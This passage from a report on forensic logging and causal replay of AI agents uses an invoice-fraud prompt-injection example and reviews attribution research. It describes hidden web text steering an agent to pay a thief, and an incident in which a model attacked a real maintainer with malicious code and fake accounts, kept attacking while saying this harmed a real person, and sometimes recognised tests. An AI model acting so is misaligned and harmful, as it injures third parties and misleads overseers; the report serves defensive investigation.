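If the holder asks for erasure on 5 June, before the complaint, the firm has a weaker case for keeping the record because there is no dispute to cite. The firm could reply that it still needs the record to check its payments and that this need outweighs the holder's objection. It may also ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. A request to erase an account number four days after a payment to that account is also a good reason to check the payment.

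### Redaction, tokens and key destruction

| Method | What an investigator of the invoice payment can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Redact before storage | Read the instruction, but not match its account number to the payment | The firm can't undo a mistake |
| Replace values with consistent tokens | See that the page and the payment contain the same number | The tokens also link one person's data across runs |
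| Encrypt each item and later destroy its key | Everything until then, nothing afterwards | The whole item goes, including harmless text |
| Redact after a delay | Everything during the delay, then whatever the redaction leaves | No protection from a break-in during the delay |

Redaction before storage best protects the people named in a page, but an attacker can exploit it. If the filter removes everything that looks like an email address, the attacker could write a hidden instruction in that form, such as pay-only-the-new-account@example.com, and the recorder would delete the evidence of the attack.

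Replacing account numbers with tokens preserves more information. The software computes a keyed hash of each account number and stores a token such as ACCOUNT-7f3a in its place (a real token would be longer). If ACCOUNT-7f3a appears in the web page and the payment request but not in the email or the PDF, the investigator can draw the same conclusion as from the real number. Someone with the key can compute the token for the number in the bank's record and confirm that it matches. The software has to remove spaces before hashing, or the same number written with and without spaces will produce different tokens.

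If the same person always gets the same token, a reader can follow that person through thousands of runs, and a single known event may reveal who they are. For example, if only one supplier received EUR 18,400 on 1 June, anyone who knows about the payment can identify the account behind the token. Changing the key each month limits this tracking, but an investigator looking for earlier payments to the same account then has to compute the account's token with every old key.

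Destroying an item's encryption key makes the item unreadable even on write-once storage, but only if the firm also destroys every backup of the key. PPC Land notes that the content stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption. Fulfilling one person's deletion request can also make a whole page unreadable, unless the firm encrypts the sensitive passages separately.

Delayed redaction suits most investigations, which need the exact text early on. But under the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines, immediate anonymisation, with immediate deletion of the original, counts in the controller's favour when it balances interests. A firm that waits loses some of that benefit.

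The invoice firm could combine these methods. It would immediately mask passwords and obvious health details, encrypt each full copy with its own key, and after 90 days replace names with tokens in the copies from payment runs. It would keep the account numbers readable until those copies expire at 12 months, because a late investigation would need them.

### Erasing an item without breaking the log

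Hash-chained event logs share a problem with blockchains, in that changing an old entry leaves a visible mismatch. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) strongly discourage putting personal data on a chain as plain text. They describe keeping the data elsewhere and putting only a keyed hash or a cryptographic commitment on the chain. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB says the same measures could be useful there.

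A simple commitment is a hash with a long random number r added to the content:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ page).

The log holds c, and the content store holds the page and r. An investigator with access to both can recompute c and confirm that the page is unchanged. If the firm deletes the page and every copy of r, nobody can use c to test guesses about the page's contents, and the log and its chain stay intact. Deleting r also prevents anyone from checking the supplier's backup against c, so the firm should keep r for any run under a legal hold.

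If the colleague asks for erasure, the firm can store a new version of the email without the sentence about the hospital, delete the old version and its r, and add a log entry giving the date and reason without naming the colleague. It also has to search memory notes, sub-agents' reports and any other run that used the email. Erasure is much easier if the recorder saves each item once, because in a 100-step run logged as full requests, the sentence could appear almost 100 times.

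Sometimes the log entry itself contains personal data, such as a name in an email subject. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft handles this by replacing the entry with a tombstone record. The tombstone keeps the old record's ID, timestamp, link to the previous record and signature, if it had one. It also gives the type of record, the reason for deletion and the date. The rest of the old record is deleted.

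In the invoice chain, the web page record had the hash a41c, and the payment record after it contains that value. Replacing the web page record with a tombstone breaks the link because the tombstone has a different hash. Sharif therefore adds a tombstone_hash field containing a41c, and a checking program accepts the break if this field matches the value in the next record. The later records don't change, so the chain still ends in 09df and an outside timestamp for that value remains valid.

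This requires trust in whoever can edit the log. Anyone who can read the payment record can copy a41c from it, so an employee who wants to hide the fraudulent page could replace its record with a tombstone that contains a41c, cites a privacy request and gives an invented date. The chain check would still pass. The old signature doesn't help, because nobody can verify it without the deleted record.

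A second person should therefore approve and sign each tombstone. The firm should also add a matching entry to the end of its current log and get an outside timestamp for that entry. An investigator can then see who approved the deletion and the latest date it could have happened, but still can't check whether the missing record was harmless.

Sharif also recommends keeping a content fingerprint in the tombstone, if the original record had one. The fingerprint is a plain SHA-256 hash of the full content and can later prove that the content existed. The hash of a long email reveals little. But if the content is a short payment request in which only the account number is unknown, an attacker could recover the number from the hash in seconds or minutes, so the firm would still hold a form of the data it had agreed to erase. The draft's claim that nobody can reverse the fingerprint is true only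 of content that nobody can guess. For short content, the firm should leave the fingerprint out of the tombstone.

### Stored emails in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting an email in transit unless at least one party consents, and the Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to stored mail. A firm that copies messages addressed to it, after they arrive in its own mailbox, is unlikely to violate either law.

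Some states require consent from every party to a communication. California's wiretapping law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, and plaintiffs have used it against companies that process communications for others. In Ambriz v. Google (2025), a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim over Google's AI tool for customer service calls, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls for its own purposes. A logging vendor that trains its models on customers' emails could face a similar claim.

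California's general privacy law gives residents the right to see the data larger businesses hold about them and to have it deleted, and it covers employees and business contacts. It excludes much lawfully public information, so it would apply more readily to the bookkeeper's email than to the supplier's web page. A business may refuse to delete data it needs for security or a legal claim. Most other states' general privacy laws don't cover people acting for their employer, so the bookkeeper would usually have no deletion right under them.

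## Testing whether captured content caused the action

To determine whether the hidden text made the agent pay the thief, an investigator needs to know what the agent would have done without it. Even a complete record of the invoice run doesn't show this. The most direct way to find out is to run the agent again with the text removed.

Counting past incidents is a poor way to test whether content caused an action. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a large set of simulated attacks on agents. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the test's designers had put the attack in a service reply in 84.6% of the tasks. The first figure therefore mostly reflects the test's design and is little evidence that service replies are especially dangerous. A firm that finds a web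 page in most of its failed runs should likewise check how many of its successful runs contained one.

### The effect of one input

The effect of an input x on an action A is the probability of the action with the input minus the probability without it:

effect = P(A | context with x) − P(A | same context without x).

The investigator reruns the agent with and without the captured content, keeping the model version, its settings, the user's request and all other inputs the same. Because a model's output is partly random, a single run of each version provides very little evidence, so the investigator has to use repeated runs to estimate how likely the action is with the content and without it.

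Suppose the investigator takes the recorded context from just before the payment and gives it to the same model 20 times. The investigator then replaces the hidden text with harmless text and runs the model another 20 times. A run counts as a wrong payment if the model tries to pay any account except the supplier's. In this invented example, that happens in 16 of the 20 runs with the hidden text and 1 of the 20 without it:

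16/20 − 1/20 = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

The text therefore raises the chance of a wrong payment by an estimated 75 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 46 to 88 points by Newcombe's method for comparing two proportions. Five runs on each side, with 4 wrong payments with the text and 0 without it, would give a similar estimate but an interval of 19 to 96. Even 20 runs on each side may be too few to detect a small effect. For example, 3 wrong payments with the text and 1 without it would give an interval of −11 to 31, which is compatible with no effect.

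The supplier cares about one particular payment, not an average. Of the 16 wrong payments with the text, about one would probably have happened anyway, so the chance that a given wrong payment depended on the text is

(0.80 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.94.

This assumes that the text never prevents a wrong payment. With so few runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 99%.

The investigator should define the action before starting. Suppose all 16 wrong payments made with the hidden text present went to the thief, while the one made without it went to the supplier's number with two digits transposed. Counting only payments to the thief, rather than all wrong payments, would change the result from 16 against 1 to 16 against 0. Either definition is reasonable, but an investigator who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that suits the client.

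### Removing or replacing an input

Counterfactual replay is easy in the invoice case because the payment is the model's next output after reading the page. The investigator needs only the context and can stop each run when the model calls the payment tool. If the agent had taken another 25 steps before paying, the replay would also need a source of tool results, such as a recording or a simulator. In both cases, the replay must have no access to the real payment tool.

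*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software for this kind of test. The software can replace a tool result, edit the context, force a different action or swap the model, then let the agent continue several times and report the range of outcomes with confidence intervals. It can also rerun the model's decision at a chosen step without changing anything. This helps locate where the agent chose a harmful action, which is often earlier than the step that carries it out.

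Asking the model to decide again at an early step also changes every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah's software therefore picks the last step at which a new decision still significantly changes the outcome. It found the right step in a simulated three-step process with a known cause. Shah reports no tests on real incidents.

Another approach looks for a change that would have prevented the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a model suggest up to three corrections to a step and attributes the failure to that step if any of them turns failure into success. It reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). However, it reran the later steps only in the programming tasks, which account for 201 of those repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted the outcome. A successful repair also does not prove that the original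 step was at fault, since an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo to account for luck. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop. After a failure, a second model chooses a step and proposes a different action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every earlier tool result is identical byte for byte, and lets the agent continue five times from the new action. As the placebo, it also lets the agent continue five times from its original action. The score is the difference in success rates between the two sets of runs.

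The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points across 62 failures, but its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Making a strong model change the last step, instead of letting it choose which step to change, lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the last step before the harm is not necessarily the one to test. The 62 failures were also unusually repeatable. Agents that restarted from their original action succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. Testing a mistake that an agent makes once in 20 runs would take far more than five continuations.

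*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to block attacks while an agent is working. Before each tool call, the software reruns the decision with versions of the external inputs that omit commands but keep useful facts. It holds the agent's earlier actions fixed so that only the inputs differ. If the model still makes a call with much the same meaning, the software allows it.

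With the defence software running, no attack in the standard tests succeeded, but performance on legitimate tasks fell by about 3% and token use doubled. Attackers who knew the defence and could refine their text over many attempts succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences. Because the software keeps facts stated on a page, it may let through a payment based on a false account number.

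An investigator can use that weakness to tell an injection from misleading content. Suppose the hidden text gives the thief's account number and orders the agent to use it. The investigator adds a third set of 20 runs that keeps the number but removes the order. If wrong payments fall from 16 to 2, the agent was mainly following the order. If there are still 15, the false number was enough to cause wrong payments without the order.

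### Tracing attention and reading the transcript

Replay takes a lot of compute when a context contains hundreds of passages, so an investigator may want to narrow the search first. One way is to examine the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) measures the attention between each passage in the context and the model's output. It counts only the tokens with the highest weights in each passage, because most tokens carry little information about the passage's influence. It also repeats the calculation on random selections of passages, because the model's attention can be split among several passages that support the same output.

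On one question-answering dataset with planted instructions, 95% of the passages AttnTrace picked out were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. An earlier method scored 80% on both measures and took more than 100 seconds per case, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace.

This method needs access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model as a stand-in. The result then shows which passage influenced the stand-in, so the investigator should still test that passage on the original model.

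Having a model read the transcript and name the step that went wrong takes even fewer resources. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each run, experts had marked the step at which failure became inevitable and the part of the system responsible.

| What the model could use | Correct part of the system | Correct step |
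|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| The complete record | 66% | 30% |
| The complete record and replay | 67% | 33% |

Complete records helped much more than replay did. In this experiment, the model proposed likely steps and then used replay to check them, so replay was unlikely to find a step that the model had overlooked. The runs were ordinary failures at tasks such as programming and research, and the model had the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the complete record fell to 26%. The experts also sometimes disagreed when they first marked the steps independently. A model's reading of the invoice run is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses but weak evidence of cause.

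### What each method needs from the record

| Method | The record must contain | If the firm has only a hash or a dead link |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with one input removed or replaced | The complete context at that step, the model version and its settings, and the tool results for any later steps | The investigator can't recreate the run with the page, so there is nothing to compare |
| Replay with commands removed, as in AttriGuard | The same, with a label showing which passages came from outside | The investigator has no text from which to remove commands |
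| Replay with a different action, as in CausalFlow and ReplayRCA | Every action and tool result in order, and tools the investigator can restore | The agent would continue without the page it had read |
| Attention tracing | The exact text the model received, divided by source, and its output | The model can't give attention to missing text |
| Reading the transcript | The inputs and outputs of every step | The reader has to guess what the page contained |

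A matching page from the supplier's backup would fill the gap, once the investigator had run it through the same extraction software.

### Checking the replay first

A replay can give consistent results and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the state of a run at 24 points, restored five copies of each, and compared how the copies and the original run continued. A fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions, so any difference came from the restoration.

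The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong place. When the researchers saved and restored that position as well, every copy matched the live run.

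The agent's final result was the same in every run, so checking only the final results would have missed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much such errors would change a language model's behaviour. In the invoice example, 20 similar replays don't prove that the replay is faithful, because all 20 could be missing the same label or system instruction.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that investigators measure a replay's fidelity before interpreting it. Where exact replay is possible, investigators would compare a restored run with an unedited live run. Otherwise, they would check that restored and live runs produce the same behaviour at similar rates, within a margin set in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay. ReplayRCA, which they did not review, comes closer because it checks every earlier tool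 result, but such checks are much easier in a simulated shop than in a firm whose tools connect to live services.

The firm can take most of these measurements before anything goes wrong. Each month it could replay 50 ordinary payment runs without changes and count how often the model makes the same payment. After an incident, it has only one live run for comparison. If none of 20 unedited replays produces the wrong payment, the replay may be missing something, or the payment may have been rare, since 20 such replays can't rule out a true rate as high as 14%.

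### Models that vary or disappear

A hosted model can give different answers to the same context even at its least random setting. Shah attributes this partly to small rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests. Repeated runs largely solve this problem, because the effect is the difference between how often the action occurs with the hidden text and how often it occurs without it. The investigator should alternate between the two kinds of run, rather than finishing one kind first, so that a change in the service isn't mistaken for an effect of the text.

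Retired models are harder to deal with, because once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can normally run it, and its successor may behave quite differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, placed several models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The drop may be partly due to Mythos 5.1 recognising that it was in a test. Either way, a replay on Mythos 5.1 would have revealed little about what Mythos 5 did.

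The firm should therefore run its tests soon after an incident, and check a model's retirement date before choosing it for work that moves money. It can keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely. In Shah's tests, such a model replayed exactly when it ran locally with one request at a time and a fixed random seed.

### Two sufficient inputs

Suppose the thief also put the new account number in the email, and either source is enough to mislead the agent. With both sources, the agent makes 16 wrong payments in 20 runs. If the investigator removes only the page or only the email, the agent still makes 16, because the other source contains the number. Testing one input at a time would suggest that neither had any effect.

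The remedy is to test the combinations:

| Inputs containing the thief's number | Wrong payments in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Page only | 16 |
| Email only | 16 |
| Both | 16 |

The page and the email together raise the rate by 75 points, and either one alone raises it by the same amount. If the parties need to divide responsibility, they can use the Shapley value, which is one way to do so. It averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. The page adds 75 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 37.5 points, as is the email's. This split describes the experiment, and a court might divide the loss differently.

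The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so running each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs. The investigator can begin by removing every input that contains the thief's number. If there are then fewer wrong payments, they can put the inputs back one at a time.

### Changes in length, position and later notes

Deleting the hidden text also shortens the context and moves everything after it, and either change could affect the model. Anthropic found that position had a large effect when it investigated attacks its own models had made on real systems. It edited a transcript to include a reminder that the model should interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

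The investigator should therefore replace the hidden text with harmless text of the same length, such as the supplier's opening hours. In another 20 runs, the investigator could keep the hidden text and replace an unrelated passage of similar length. If the number of wrong payments stays near 16, the act of editing probably did not cause the difference.

The replacement should also reach the model the same way as the original, because models treat text differently depending on where it comes from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that placed the same false claim either in the model's own reasoning or in a user, tool or memory message. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 points when the claim was moved.

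An agent's notes can hide the effect of a page it read. If the agent relied on its note about the page when it paid, removing the page but not the note may leave the number of wrong payments at 16. That result shows only that the page had no further effect once the note existed. To measure the page's whole effect, the investigator has to remove it, restart the run from a point before the agent read it, and let the agent write new notes.

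### Influence and authority

A large effect doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong. If the investigator removed the PDF invoice, the agent might be unable to pay the supplier, because the PDF contains the correct account number. The PDF therefore has a large effect on correct payments without being an attack.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether causal measurements can distinguish such cases, using 24 cases like the following. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the user gives Alice's account number, and in another the agent looks it up with a legitimate tool. The user has authorised the same payment in both. In a third, the money goes to Mallory, whom the user never mentioned.

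They then used a score that compares how much the user's request and the external material each support the action. Moving Alice's number from the user to the tool made the payment look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than changing the recipient to Mallory did. On the same cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

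These results look much worse than those He and colleagues reported, partly because Ahad and colleagues designed their cases to be difficult. The causal test is still useful to an investigator, who has already established that the payment was wrong and wants to know why. But the results mean the investigator has to answer two questions separately. Replay can show that the page changed the account, and the clerk's request and the firm's payment rules show whether a page was allowed to change it.

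The answer can be unclear if the user has told the agent to act on text that someone else wrote. He et al. exclude cases where a user tells an agent to carry out every item in a file that an attacker can edit. The clerk's request to pay the invoice arguably allowed the agent to take the account from the PDF, but it did not allow the agent to take it from a web page.

### AISI's replay of a real attack

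In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model could also reach the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

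During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have attacked because it misunderstood the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by changing the information available to it.

The researchers started from a compaction summary of the run, made just before the model submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model continued from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access answered its tool calls. Another model judged whether the first was still attacking. The researchers tested nine different counts of added statements, with 25 continuations for each.

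Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. By the definition above, the prohibition lowered the attack rate by 88 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 66 to 96. The evidence about the maintainer had no visible effect on the attack rate, so a simple misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

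The researchers also stopped the model and asked it about the situation. After about four added statements, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet it kept attacking when they let it continue. Its answers alone would have misled an investigator about how it would act.

Anthropic had a similar experience with another attack, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public package library. In July the company said, based largely on the model's written reasoning, that the model appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In later replays, stronger evidence that a system was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. At one point in the transcript, the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the rate of harmful actions stayed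 near 45%. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs.

AISI's experiment has limits that would also apply to a similar test by the invoice firm. The model was working from a summary that already described its earlier attacks, and it may have continued partly because it had started. The simulator could not reproduce the internet exactly. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often. In the separate set of 100 exercises, it said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. An agent that suspects its payment tool is fake might pay more freely than it would in real work.

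### Wording the conclusion

The investigator's wording should go no further than the evidence. For the invoice, it could be:

| Evidence | Wording the investigator can use |
|---|---|
| A log entry with the page's address | "The agent's software requested this page before the payment. We do not know what the page contained." |
| The full context | "The model received this text before it made the payment." |
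| The full context, with the thief's number in no other earlier input | "This page is the likely source of the account number." |
| Replay on a different model | "Text like this can cause a similar model to pay the wrong account." |
| Replay on the same model, without a fidelity check | "In our reruns, wrong payments rose from 1 in 20 to 16 in 20 when the text was present. We have not measured how closely the reruns match live runs." |
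| Replay on the same model, with a fidelity check, replacement text of equal length and tests of the other inputs | "The hidden text very probably caused this payment." |

In the last case the report should still give the counts, the interval and the definition of a wrong payment, so that the other side's expert can repeat the test. A civil court will often ask only whether the text more likely than not caused the payment. The estimate of 94% and its lower limit of 57% both meet that standard, but the lower limit accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in the replay.

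A test that finds no difference needs equally careful wording. If the agent makes one wrong payment in 20 runs with the text and one in 20 without it, the 95% interval for the difference is −19 to 19 percentage points. The investigator can write that the test found no effect and would probably have detected a large one, but not that the page did not contribute to the wrong payment.
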